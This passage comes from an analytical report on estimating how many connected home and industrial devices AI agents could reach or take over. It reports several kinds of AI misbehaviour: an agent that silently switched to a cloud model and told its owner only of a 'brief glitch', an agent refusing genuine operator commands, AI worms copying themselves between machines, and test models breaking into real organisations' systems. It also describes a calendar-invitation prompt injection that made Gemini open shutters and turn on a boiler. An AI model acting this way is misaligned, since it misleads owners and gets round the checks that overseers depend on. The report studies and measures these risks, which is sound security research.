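A flaw like DJI's opens a whole fleet or none of it, so a percentage of devices describes it badly. It makes more sense to list the fleets and give each a probability of failure. For maker i, let Nᵢ be the number of devices connected to its servers. Let pᵢ be the chance that, within a year, the stated agent finds and uses a flaw in those servers, and qᵢ the share of the fleet that such a flaw would open. The expected number of usable devices is then the sum, over all makers, of

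Nᵢ × pᵢ × qᵢ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten makers each have 10 million connected devices, and that each maker has a 1% chance per year of a failure that opens its whole fleet. The expected number of devices opened in a year is 1 million, but in most years none would be opened, and a single maker's failure would open 10 million. If the 100 million devices instead failed independently, each with a 1% chance per year, the expected number would be the same, but about 1 million would be opened every year. If all ten makers rented the same cloud platform, a flaw in it could open all 100 million at once.

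| | Devices fail one by one | Ten separate fleets | Ten fleets on one platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number per year | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance that no device is usable | Practically zero | 90% | 99% |
| Likely number if there are any | Very close to 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Worst case | 100 million, but practically impossible | 100 million, but practically impossible | 100 million, with a 1% chance |

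The expected number alone is misleading, because the separate fleets contribute nothing in nine years out of ten and no one would ever observe the figure of 1 million. The worst case alone is also misleading, because it equals the number of connected devices, however careful the makers are. An estimate should include both, along with the chance of at least one failure. It should also record which makers share a platform, since that greatly changes the chance of the worst case.

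These are totals for a year, while an internet scan describes a single day. If flaws stay open for 30 days on average, the expected number on any one day is 1 million × 30/365, or about 82,000, which is the figure to compare with a scan. DJI's flaw stayed open for roughly two weeks after the company says it discovered the problem, and for an unknown time before that.

The hardest part is estimating p. An analyst could count the known failures among many makers over several years, but would miss flaws that nobody discovered or that makers fixed quietly. A single maker's history provides very little information. Five years without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of failure as high as 45%.

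Cases involving robot vacuums suggest that serious flaws are not very rare. According to Digitpatrox, attackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse. In 2025 South Korean agencies reported flaws that could expose camera images or stored photos in vacuums from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal, while models from Samsung, LG and Roborock did well. Although three of the six brands had these flaws, 50% would be far too high for p, because a flaw in one model may give access only to that model or to only one device at a time.

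### Access that owners grant

An owner who connects an agent to the home removes the need for any flaw. Several products now offer this, with rather different permissions.

Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on large language models, can operate products from Philips Hue, Roborock and other makers, according to Amazon. The owner typically links a brand's account once, and Alexa can then use the functions the brand has made available to it, which may be fewer than in the brand's own app. Google's Gemini for Home, which replaces Google Assistant on its speakers, also works with devices the household has already connected. In September 2026, Google announced a Google Home connection that extends this access to general agents from other companies, such as Claude.

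Home Assistant is free software that links devices of many brands through a computer in the home and lets the owner choose which of them an assistant can access. People often combine it with OpenClaw, a program for running agents on their own hardware. Only the owner then decides how much the agent may do, and an owner in a hurry may allow everything.

Owners grant agents very different levels of access. One agent can read a thermostat but not change it. Another can lock the door but needs a spoken code to unlock it, and a third can do anything its owner can. A count of devices that owners have shared with agents is much more useful if it separates permission to read from permission to command, and notes which commands need the owner's confirmation.

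### What Amazon's figures count

Amazon's announcements about Alexa+ contain many large numbers, none of which is a number of granted devices.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| "Tens of thousands" | Services and device types that Alexa+ works with, including restaurant booking |
| "Tens of millions" (January 2026) | Customers who could opt in |
| 97% | Share of Amazon's devices that can support Alexa+ |
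| Two to three times more | How much more customers engage with Alexa |
| Over 2.6 billion | Smart-home actions by Alexa in Japan in a year |

The meaning of Alexa+'s customer count has changed as outlets repeated it. TechCrunch's *Amazon says 97% of its devices can support Alexa+* gives tens of millions as the number who can opt in, up from over 1 million with access by June 2025. GMX's *Amazon expands Alexa+ with new Alexa.com rollout for Early Access users* gives tens of millions as the number who use it. The two groups could differ greatly in size, and some users will never connect a smart-home device. In *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, Hively (2026) reported in October that Amazon has since made Alexa+ free for all Prime members. They can also use it in a web browser, without any device in the home. The higher engagement reported in Amazon's *Alexa+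 launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) includes searches and bookings as well as smart-home control.

The Japanese figure is the closest to the data needed for a count. An Amazon manager gave it at the launch of Alexa+ in Japan, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), an account of the event on a Japanese news site. It equals about 7 million actions a day, which would involve about 7 million devices if people operate each one once a day, or about 50 million if they operate each one once a week. A single request to turn everything off may also count as one action or as ten.

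Those 2.6 billion actions came almost entirely from the older Alexa, which follows set commands and is hardly an agent. When a household moves to Alexa+, the new assistant can get access to the air conditioner and lights the household connected years earlier. The number of devices granted to agents then rises even though nobody has bought, connected or reconfigured anything. Most growth in granted devices over the next few years may come from such upgrades, and a survey that asks owners what they have newly connected would miss it.

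Any rough estimate of how many devices owners worldwide have let Alexa+ control depends on assumptions. If 10 million homes use it and have connected two devices each, the total is 20 million. If 50 million homes have connected five each, it is 250 million. Even the lower figure is nearly seven times the three million exposed cameras and recorders that Zukas counted, so agents can probably reach far more devices through access that owners grant than through exposure. Both estimates leave out the smart speakers themselves, each of which has a microphone.

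### A calendar invitation that opened the shutters

Someone other than the owner may influence what an agent does with a device it is allowed to use. A language model receives as text both the owner's request and any material it looks up, such as emails or web pages. If that material contains something phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it, which researchers call indirect prompt injection.

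In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed in a real home that an attacker can exploit the access an owner has given an agent. They hid instructions in ordinary items such as calendar invitations, then had the owner ask Google's Gemini assistant about the day's events. In their demonstrations, Gemini switched off lights, opened window shutters and turned on a boiler without the owner asking for any of this. The attacker needed no password and never contacted the devices. Gemini sent the commands through the permissions the owner had given it, so the shutters received them like any other command.

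The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. This percentage reflects their judgement of how serious the threats are, not how often attacks succeed. The demonstrations show that the attack worked on a widely used product, but they don't show in what share of homes or attempts it would work.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, before they published. Google added detection of hidden instructions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and requests for users to confirm sensitive actions. Confirmation is probably the most dependable of these for a lock or a boiler, because it works even if the model has been fooled. But owners who have to approve every change to a light will look for a way to turn off the confirmation requests.

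Because of hijacking, a count of the devices that strangers can use must include some that owners granted to agents. Let h be the share of granted devices that a stranger could operate this way. In the invented country from the first section, owners had granted 36,000 cameras to an assistant, and a stranger could use 21,456 cameras by other means. If h were 5%, hijacking would give the stranger 1,800 cameras, nearly all of which the stranger could not already use. But one flaw in a widely used assistant may affect every home that has it, so h is more likely to change for many homes at once than to stay steady. Google's fixes presumably lowered h for all its users at about the same time.

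### Three agents on a home network

An attacker can get into a home that an agent controls through the equipment and connections around the agent, as well as through the text it reads. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines that equipment and those connections, and deliberately excludes prompt injection. It compares agents hosted in the cloud, agents running on hardware in the home, and mixtures of the two.

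Their test home was one they used every day. The agents ran on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel computer, each with a different company's model, and they exchanged messages over MQTT. Home Assistant gave the agents access to 13 devices: five lights, three switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. The count is 12 if a speaker is neither a sensor nor an actuator.

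| What they measured | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a test message to go out and come back | 23 milliseconds on average on the faster link, 64 on the slower | They did not test it on a lock or valve |
| Whether the broker rejected forged or repeated commands | It accepted all four types they tried | The sender already had a login for the broker |
| Data leaving the home in ten minutes | None for 280 device operations, and 65 kilobytes for ten calls to a cloud model | The workloads were different |
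| Time out of contact when the phone lost Wi-Fi | 35.7 seconds | One backup route |

The first result is encouraging because an electric door lock takes about half a second to turn, so a monitoring program that detects the command after 23 milliseconds has time to intervene. The program would be too late to stop a solid-state switch, which acts in under five milliseconds. The phone's 35-second gap means that an agent could act just before losing its connection, and nobody could see a record of the action until afterwards.

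The forged commands matter more for measuring reach. The broker did not verify who sent a message, so any program with a login could pose as one of the agents, repeat an old command or write directly to the channel for safety messages. An intruder with a login would not need to break into the 13 devices one at a time, so v in the foothold multiplier could be close to 100% for this home, even if every bulb and camera had excellent security.

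The forgeries also led the agent in charge to treat the whole channel as untrustworthy and refuse genuine commands from its operators, who had to convince it through a separate messaging app. An attacker could presumably use similar forgeries to disable such a home without controlling anything in it.

In another test, the researchers gave the phone's agent more sensor data than its local model could process. The software switched to a cloud model without telling anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". An owner who believes the system keeps all data in the home could be wrong precisely when something unusual is happening.

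Zhan and colleagues conclude that security depends more on where agents run and how they connect than on the model or the prompt. Their measurements show that this architecture matters, since no improvement to a model would make the broker check signatures, but not that it matters more. The researchers did not vary the models or prompts, or measure prompt injection, so they had nothing to compare the effect of architecture with. Their finding that no data left the home applies only to traffic to and from devices. By their own description, the agents' calls to their models went to cloud providers.

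By late 2025, according to a secondhand figure, people had found over 40,000 OpenClaw gateways exposed on the public internet. Owners give their agents instructions through these programs. Many of them probably control no physical devices. But one that does can carry a stranger's commands past the router to equipment that a scan would miss, and the scan would record only a single computer.

### Whether granted devices belong in the count

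There is a good case for leaving out devices that owners have given agents access to. An attack surface normally means the places where somebody can get in without permission, and an owner who connects an assistant to the lights has given permission. Including these devices would make the count a measure of smart-home assistant sales instead of security. It would also count against a maker that replaces an insecure cloud service with a well-designed connection for agents.

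The count should include devices that owners have granted agents access to, because it is meant to cover every device an agent could use, and these are probably the largest group. They are also the easiest to use for an agent that acts beyond its instructions. It needs no skill to use them, so better security on the devices would not reduce their number. Permission and attack also can't always be cleanly separated. In the hijacking of Gemini, unauthorised commands were carried out through authorised access.

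The count can include both open devices and devices that owners have granted agents access to, as long as it reports the two separately. Suppose that over a year the number of open devices in a country falls from 10,000 to 5,000 while the number of granted devices rises from 1 million to 1.5 million. A combined total would rise by 49% and hide the halving of open devices. Separate figures would show that makers had improved security and that owners had handed over more control.

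| Line | What to report |
|---|---|
| Open or open to takeover one at a time | Number on a stated date, for a stated agent profile |
| Connected to a maker's cloud | Number per fleet, chance of failure in a year, and worst case |
| Granted, read only | Number per assistant and for all its copies |
| Granted, with commands | The same, with the number that need confirmation |
| Granted and open to hijacking | Number that a stranger could operate through the owner's agent |

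A device can appear in several lines of the table. A Roborock vacuum that its owner has connected to Alexa+ depends on Roborock's servers and on Amazon's, and either could fail. Manufacturers and assistant companies already have most of the numbers for this table, since their servers record which devices are connected and which permissions are active. Outside researchers can estimate how many devices owners have given agents access to only by surveying owners, many of whom will have forgotten what they connected.

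## What share of reachable devices an agent can take over

The takeover rate, t, is the share of protected devices (those that are reachable but neither open nor granted) that a given agent could gain use of. This rate depends heavily on the agent. In tests by Palisade Research, leading models' success rate at copying themselves to other computers rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

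The agent's overall takeover rate, t, also depends on how well owners and makers maintain the devices. If we sort the devices into groups by condition, t is the sum of Wⱼ × tⱼ over all groups, where Wⱼ is the share of devices in group j and tⱼ is the agent's takeover rate in that group.

| Condition | Share of devices | Agent's rate in the group | Contribution to t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current software, strong password | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
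| Old software with a known flaw | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Easily guessed password | 1% | 80% | 0.80% |
| All | 100% | | 1.34% |

The worst-maintained 1% of devices account for 60% of the takeovers. If half of their owners brought them up to the standard of well-maintained devices, the share of reachable devices the agent can take over (t) would fall to 0.94% without any change in the agent. If the agent instead became twice as good at taking over well-maintained devices, t would rise only to 1.43%.

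### Operation CameraSwarm

These rates can be compared with a real campaign, in which one operator took over at least 14,530 devices made by Dahua between 17 June and 22 July 2026. *Operation CameraSwarm*, by the security company Hunt.io, reconstructs the campaign from files the operator accidentally left public on a server.

| Route | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 12,324 | 85% |
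| Flaws that bypass the login | 1,923 | 13% |
| Dahua's relay, using only a serial number | 283 | 2% |

The three rows add up to exactly 14,530, so the total assumes that the operator never took the same device by two routes. The first row counts addresses, and some of the devices were recorders, so the operator may have been able to see pictures from well over 14,530 cameras.

Hunt.io doesn't report any use of AI. The operator worked from a rented server, mostly with published software written by other people. An agent that can run the same software should be able to achieve about as much, so the campaign suggests a minimum for what a capable agent could do. But the campaign isn't typical. A week earlier, Hunt.io had described another operator who targeted 58 Dahua cameras.

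The camera compromises that Hunt.io could confirm and locate were concentrated in Ukraine and Russia, but the attacker's largest single haul came from internet providers in Mexico and Vietnam. SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* nonetheless places all the cameras in those two countries.

Press accounts also disagree about passwords. Paganini (2026), in *Inside Operation CameraSwarm*, summarises the case as "no password needed for most", while IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) attributes most of it to password guessing, which Hunt.io's counts clearly support.

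Paganini's version probably comes from a comment in the operator's code that 89.4% of the live devices on Dahua's relay required no login. That percentage applies only to the relay, which supplied 2% of the total. It may also overstate how many of those cameras the operator could control, because Dahua told Hunt.io that the relay only opens a path to a camera. The operator's files also mention an earlier scan that found 2,246 live devices by serial number. If 89.4% of those had required no login, the operator could have had about 2,000, but Hunt.io counts only 283. If the comment is right, most of the 283 were open devices, which belong in s rather than t.

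### Old flaws and reused passwords

The operator succeeded in large part because the cameras were poorly maintained. Dahua has offered a fix for the two login flaws since October 2021. According to IntelFusions, the US government added the flaws to its list of those under active attack in August 2024 and gave federal agencies three weeks to fix them. The operator started using the flaws in July 2026, so the 1,923 cameras had probably gone without the update for nearly five years.

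A password can be weak even if it isn't the factory default. Hunt.io found the same custom password on 11 devices, probably because one installer had set it for many customers. The operator's word list already included it. Owners of such cameras may believe their passwords are private.

The operator also added an account to each of the 1,923 cameras. The account survives a change of the owner's password and, on most models, a factory reset, so the operator may still be able to use a camera after its owner has fixed the original weakness. A count of the cameras this operator can use would have to include that one, even though a count for a new agent would not.

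### How many devices the operator tried

Calculating a takeover rate requires the number of devices tried as well as the number taken over, and Hunt.io gives no total for the campaign. The recovered logs cover 24 runs of the password-guessing software, nine of which did not get into any devices.

The success rate can be calculated for only one evening, when the operator tried the same list of about 55,000 addresses three times. The rates were 0, 0.044% and 0.38%, or roughly 0, 24 and 209 devices. The devices can't have changed much in one evening, so the operator's software or settings probably caused most of the difference. Comments in the code describe the operating system silently dropping thousands of connections.

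At a success rate of 0.38%, taking over 12,324 devices would require about 3.2 million attempts. Zukas counted only three million exposed Hikvision and Dahua devices combined, and this software worked only on devices that use Dahua's protocol. The operator must have had a higher success rate on other lists or tried many devices repeatedly. If the operator tried a million different devices in all, password guessing worked on about 1.2% of them. An overall rate between 0.4% and a few percent seems plausible, but the files don't narrow it further.

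Even an exact rate for this operator would underestimate the share of devices a more persistent agent could take over. The software gave up on a device after a handful of wrong guesses and skipped places where the local time was outside business hours. The operator also relied on published flaws and didn't look for new ones.

### A 95% success rate on practice systems

Tests of AI agents give much higher numbers. In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) built two cooperating agents on ChatGPT 5.1. One found flaws and planned attacks, and the other carried them out. The agents succeeded in 95% of 260 runs.

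This figure is a share of runs, and there were only two targets. The agents attacked IoTGoat, router software with deliberate flaws for people to practise on, in 200 runs, and Metasploitable2, a similar practice system, in the other 60. Counted by device, they took over two out of two. Repeating each attack 20 times shows how reliable the agents are, but not how many other devices would be vulnerable.

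Some of the ten attacks on IoTGoat also do not give the attacker control of a device. One erased logs and another crashed a service. A third counted as a success if it turned a web page's background red.

The agents failed in 11 of the 200 IoTGoat runs, and in five of those the model refused to help. A model without such safeguards might have succeeded in those runs, so the agent profile should specify which safeguards are active.

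The attack times may be more informative than the success rate. Most of the attacks took less than a minute, and the slowest averaged 139 seconds. In the first section's invented example, a single agent needed about 81 years to spend an hour on each of 712,800 cameras. At one minute each, it would need about 16 months. If real devices were as quick to test, an attacker running many copies of an agent could try every camera in a country, and the number they took over would depend mainly on how many were vulnerable.

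### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, built one around a freely downloadable AI model that runs on a single data-centre graphics chip. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines that each had at least one planted flaw.

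On average, the worm identified the flaw on 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The number it fully controlled is the relevant one for counting usable devices, because an agent can watch through a camera without copying itself to it.

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of the 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 machines whose flaw the worm had identified. The paper also reports a 44% success rate over all attempts, but the worm succeeded in 346 of 954 attempts, which is 36%. The 44% is its success rate in the 785 attempts where it had found the right flaw.

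The worm succeeded in 36% of attempts but took over 70% of machines because its copies kept retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed. Results for the four simulated devices show the same effect.

| Simulated device | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt | Success per seven-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | 22 | 14 | 64% | 93% |
| Smart-home gateway | 18 | 13 | 72% | 87% |
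| Industrial sensor | 18 | 13 | 72% | 87% |
| Camera | 33 | 10 | 30% | 67% |

The last column assumes that the worm took each device at most once per run. It suits an agent with a week to spend, while the column before it suits an agent that tries once and moves on. Because each device had one planted flaw, the table can't show whether cameras are generally harder to take over than printers. Across the whole network, the worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on one machine and in only one of 54 on another.

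The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training ended. Guan and colleagues gave it access to published advisories, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws. Newly published flaws can therefore raise the takeover rate even if the agent's model stays the same.

In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, they had accidentally packaged the network's management passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. The model was no more capable than in the other runs, but the passwords gave it a completely different agent profile.

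### Models that run on TV boxes

The Toronto worm needed powerful graphics chips to run its model, although copies on weaker machines could send queries to stronger ones. Zhou and Freeman (2026), both of Anthropic, examined in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether an AI worm could operate using only cheap household devices.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two separate experiments. In one, the researchers split a small model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly. The researchers were testing whether the hardware could support a model and did not try to break into the boxes.

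In the other, they placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm had to find the other computers, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. One freely downloadable model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but couldn't complete the sequence. They did better at the setup step when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success rate at that step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. An agent's profile should therefore include what it has already learned about a type of device.

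Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs and told them to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated".

This study can't be used to estimate a takeover rate, because its agent spread among machines that required no login. The agent's four successes in five trials show that it can use open devices, but they can't be read as an 80% takeover rate.

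The objection is weaker against the claim that such a worm could spread at all, because Synthient found in its research on the Kimwolf botnet that open devices are common in this class of product. Leaving the machines open is fairly realistic for the worst TV boxes but quite unrealistic for cameras. Kurtzer's point about instructions also depends on the situation. The test fits the case of a person who wants to attack other people's devices, since that person would tell the agent to spread, but it provides very little evidence about whether an agent would try to spread without being asked.

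Kurtzer is also right that the experiments didn't demonstrate the whole scenario, in which a model running on TV boxes takes over more TV boxes. The model that completed the sequence was larger than the small models the warning is about, and it ran on simulated devices. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that models of up to 30 billion parameters still make mistakes when they combine the steps, and they claim in their title only that models "may be capable".

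### Break-ins to real systems during evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. According to Common Dreams, an OpenAI model broke into two outside companies, and three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to organisations that Anthropic did not name.

OpenAI's model exploited a previously unknown flaw to get onto the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models already had a connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Both companies were testing models without the additional safeguards in their public versions.

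These cases are the best evidence here that agents can get into systems nobody set up for them. We can't calculate a success rate from them because the accounts don't include the number of systems the models tried. The accounts also don't mention cameras or machinery. In Anthropic's case, the models weren't clearly acting beyond their instructions, since they were asked to attack something and were wrong about what it was.

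### Why rates from testbeds are too high

The takeover rate can be split into two factors:

t = f × e

Here f is the share of reachable, protected devices with a weakness that the agent could in principle exploit, and e is the share of those weak devices that it actually takes over. Every machine in the Toronto study had a planted flaw, and the VEXAIoT study used deliberately insecure systems. This put f close to 1 in both studies, so both measure something close to e.

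If f were 1% among real cameras, an agent with an e of 95% would take over 0.95% of them, and one with an e of 70% would take over 0.70%. If f were 10%, the figures would be 9.5% and 7%. An error in f can easily matter more than the difference between the two studies' results. Neither study tried to measure f, and Guan and colleagues state that their density of vulnerable machines is artificial.

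The two factors aren't fully separate. A better agent can exploit weaknesses that a worse one can't, including unpublished ones, so f has to be measured for a particular agent too.

Even the e measured in these tests is probably higher than an agent of the same ability would achieve in the field. The Toronto network had no active defences, and every machine could contact every other, whereas many real offices monitor their networks and divide them into parts. Swinea and colleagues gave their agents the target's address and a place on its network, so the agents never had to deal with a router or pick out a camera among decoys.

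Some differences point the other way. Guan and colleagues used a 2025 model that fits on one chip, and most of its failures to exploit a flaw came from badly written attack code. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes. An attacker can also concentrate on the easiest products, as the operator of CameraSwarm did. The success rate among the devices tried could then be far above t, although the total number of usable devices would be the same.

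### What a fair test would sample

A fair test would pick devices at random from a list of reachable ones, without first checking whether they are vulnerable. The sample would include well-maintained cameras that the agent will almost certainly fail to enter. Each agent would get the same tools, time and number of attempts, and an attempt would count as a success only if the agent read a sensor or operated an actuator.

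Researchers can't attack strangers' cameras to measure the share an agent can take over. They could instead buy the same mix of devices and test them in a laboratory, since scans often reveal the model and sometimes the software version. But scans can't reveal the owners' passwords, and weak passwords accounted for 85% of the CameraSwarm total. Testing only cameras with strong passwords would miss most of the vulnerable ones, and the estimate would be much too high if every camera kept its default password.

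Researchers could avoid that difficulty by testing only devices whose owners have agreed. An antivirus company like the one behind the home survey by Kumar and colleagues could invite some of its customers to take part. Volunteers may look after their devices better than average. The test would also need safeguards for actuators, so that it doesn't, for example, switch off someone's boiler in winter.

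As with open cameras, measuring low rates requires large samples. If the agent took over four of 1,000 randomly chosen cameras, the estimate would be 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 1.0%. If it took over none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Devices of the same model with the same software tend to share vulnerabilities, so the real uncertainty is larger.

In the invented population at the start of this section, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten cameras with easily guessed passwords, although that group accounts for most of the takeovers. Sampling by condition, with 300 cameras tested from each group and the results weighted by the groups' real shares, would give a much better estimate for slightly less work. The shares could come from a larger and cheaper survey, because checking a camera's software version and password strength with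 the owner's consent doesn't require an agent to attack it.

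## Measuring growth from year to year

The number of usable devices is the installed stock times the share reachable times the share of those that an agent can use, so its growth is the product of the changes in all three. Suppose that over a year the stock rises by 14%, the reachable share falls by 10% and the usable share rises by 50%. Then

1.14 × 0.90 × 1.50 = 1.54

and the number of usable devices rises by 54%. In an invented country, this could be a change from 1,000,000 installed devices, with 10% reachable and 2% of those usable, to 1,140,000 devices, with 9% reachable and 3% of those usable. The number of usable devices would rise from 2,000 to 3,078.

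Adding the three percentages also gives 54%, but only by coincidence. If each factor had risen by 50%, the sum would be 150% and the true rise 238%. The natural logarithms of the year-to-year ratios do add up to the logarithm of the total ratio, so they can show how much each factor contributed. Here the sum is 0.131 − 0.105 + 0.405 = 0.431. The usable share accounts for 94% of the growth and the stock for 30%, while the falling reachable share subtracts 24%.

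The number of usable devices can rise while the number of exposed devices falls. Suppose only exposed devices are reachable, and their share falls by 25% instead of 10%. The number exposed then falls by about 15%, which looks like an improvement in an internet scan, but the number usable rises by 28%.

This arithmetic is safer when done separately for each class of device. If shops install a billion electronic price labels that no agent can reach, the total stock rises and the reachable share falls, but the number of reachable devices stays the same.

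### Counts that someone has repeated

Measuring growth requires the same count at two dates, but most published counts have been done only once. Censys, Shodan, Bitsight and Shadowserver have each repeated at least one. Shadowserver is a nonprofit that scans the internet daily and publishes totals on public dashboards. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared data from several of these sources over three years.

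| Series | Earlier count | Later count | Change | Did the method stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, industrial hosts | 129,000 (2024) | 134,000 (early 2026) | +4% | Uncertain, because Censys often extends its coverage |
| Shodan, industrial devices | 80,800 (May 2021) | 111,100 (April 2024) | +38% | Same label, but Shodan decides what gets it |
| Shadowserver, industrial devices in the US | About 32,000 (April 2022) | 29,500 (April 2024) | −8% | Same category, but detection can change |
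| Bitsight, 13 industrial protocols | Over 180,000 (2024) | About 170,000 (most of 2025) | About −6% | Protocols yes, probes not necessarily |
| Bitsight, open cameras | 0.3% of organisations (2023) | Over 40,000 cameras (2025) | Unknown | No |

Underhill (2026) reported in July, in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, that Censys's initial figure for 2026 was 138,000, a 7% rise. In August the company removed hosts that were probably decoys rather than real devices, which nearly halved the growth. Asia's share fell from 27% to 25% in the correction, so most of the removed hosts were probably there. Removing decoys from only the 2026 figure would bias the growth rate, but Censys seems to have corrected 2024 as well, because that year's regional shares also moved slightly.

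Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) gives a figure 8% higher than the 134,000 for 2026, so starting from it would turn the rise into a fall. But the 2024 figure counts services, while the 2026 figure counts hosts, and one host may run several services.

A modest change in coverage could also produce a 4% change. According to Durumeric and colleagues, the number of IPv4 services Censys lists nearly tripled between its launch in 2015 and their evaluation, from 275 million to 794 million. Over that time, Censys went from weekly scans of 11 protocols to continuous scans for about 200, so much of the increase came from more extensive scanning. Censys also scans the relevant ports more often for several weeks after someone publishes a new flaw, so a count of the affected product could rise just because the flaw was published.

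Shodan's data go back further, to 2017. Its Trends service gives monthly totals, and a user can run the same query for every month. Kopriva found that Shodan's count of industrial devices rose sharply soon after May 2021 and then stayed around 100,000. Most of the increase was in devices that use Modbus. This pattern could mean that many devices came online at once, but a better Modbus probe would also produce it.

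Censys's count grew by about 30,000 over the same three years, which supports a real rise. But that agreement depends on Kopriva's choice of query. Censys's own label for industrial systems gave 237,200 hosts in 2024, more than three times its count for 2021. Kopriva judged the label too broad because it covered devices that use no industrial protocol, and instead searched for six common protocols, which gave 106,200. For Modbus alone, Censys found 54,770 devices, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver about 6,300.

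Bitsight's industrial series is the most useful here because it keeps the list of protocols fixed. Bitsight's *The Unforgivable Exposure of ICS/OT* reported a 12% rise in 2024, and Umbelino, in *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting*, warned that the total might reach 200,000 within a year. The count for the same 13 protocols did not reach that level. It peaked in January 2025 and was around 170,000 for the rest of the year. Bitsight then added two protocols, one for backup power supplies and one for electricity grids, which brought the total to about 180,000. As a result, the headline totals show no change between the two reports, even though the count for the original 13 protocols fell.

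Even a fixed list can miss a shift in how devices connect. Many newer controllers also run a web server or send data straight to a cloud platform. In 2025, Umbelino found that the number of devices on these additional protocols was growing slowly, so total exposure may have risen while the count for traditional protocols stayed flat.

Shadowserver's dashboards are free and cover every country, and its *Dashboard overview* says they keep IPv6 results separate from IPv4. But *New Dashboard Extensions* (2022) notes that Shadowserver constantly adds fingerprints for its device statistics, which then covered nearly 200 manufacturers. The total can therefore rise without any new devices, so the count for one long-covered brand is a better guide to growth. The dashboards launched with a rolling two-year window, so a longer series requires saving the figures regularly.

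Bitsight's 2023 and 2025 camera studies can't be compared because the first counted organisations and the second counted cameras. The 2023 study found that nearly 3% of the organisations Bitsight tracks had a camera or similar device facing the internet, and that 9% of those had at least one open feed. It counted an organisation with 200 open cameras once and left out private homes, which the 2025 study included. Cruz wrote that the situation "hasn't gotten any better" since 2023, which may be true, but these studies can't confirm it.

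### New fingerprints that look like growth

Suppose a scanner recognises 100,000 exposed devices in one year. Over the next year, the number of these devices grows by 3%, and the scanner's operator adds a fingerprint for a brand that now has 20,600 devices online. The new total is 123,600, an apparent rise of 24%. If the operator kept the previous year's replies, it can apply the new fingerprint to them, find that the brand already had 20,000 devices, and correct the growth to 3%. This works only if the earlier scan sent the kind of probe that the brand answers. Durumeric and colleagues write that Censys doesn't store every raw result, in order to limit costs, and acknowledge that this rules out some research.

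The largest growth figure for industrial equipment probably has a similar explanation. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) reports a 332% increase in exposed devices, from 6 million in 2023 to 20 million in 2024. That is an increase of about 230%, so the later figure was probably 332% of the earlier one, not 332% higher. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* reports from the same data that the number of times the scanner observed a device rose by 138%, and the number of addresses rose by 41.6%, to 1.77 million.

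The 20 million "devices" include services. There were about 11 "devices" per address in 2024, up from about five in 2023, probably because the company recognised more services on the same machines. The average site is unlikely to have doubled its equipment in a year. The 41.6% rate is the most believable of the three, but even the number of addresses is about 14 times Censys's count of hosts for 2024, so the two companies must define industrial equipment very differently.

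Censys counted about 183,000 addresses with exposed AI software in October 2025 and over 294,000 nine months later, a rise of 60%. Some of this software may control devices for its owner. The total covers 43 products, and if Censys added fingerprints for some of them during that period, part of the rise comes from improved detection.

Decoy labels can change suddenly too. Kopriva (2023), in *The strange case of Great honeypot of China*, reports that the number of addresses Shodan labelled as honeypots in one Chinese academic network jumped from about 600 to over 7.5 million in a month or two. Shodan also classed some of them as medical devices, which sharply raised China's count of exposed medical devices. Kopriva tried several of the addresses from different countries, found the relevant ports closed, and concluded that a classification error was the more likely explanation. If an analyst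 subtracts labelled decoys from a total, errors like this one will distort the result.

Mixing IPv4 and IPv6 results has the same effect. Shodan had to correct its 2020 article on remote-desktop services, *Trends in Internet Exposure*, because the March figure included IPv6 results and the earlier figures did not.

### How much the choice of month matters

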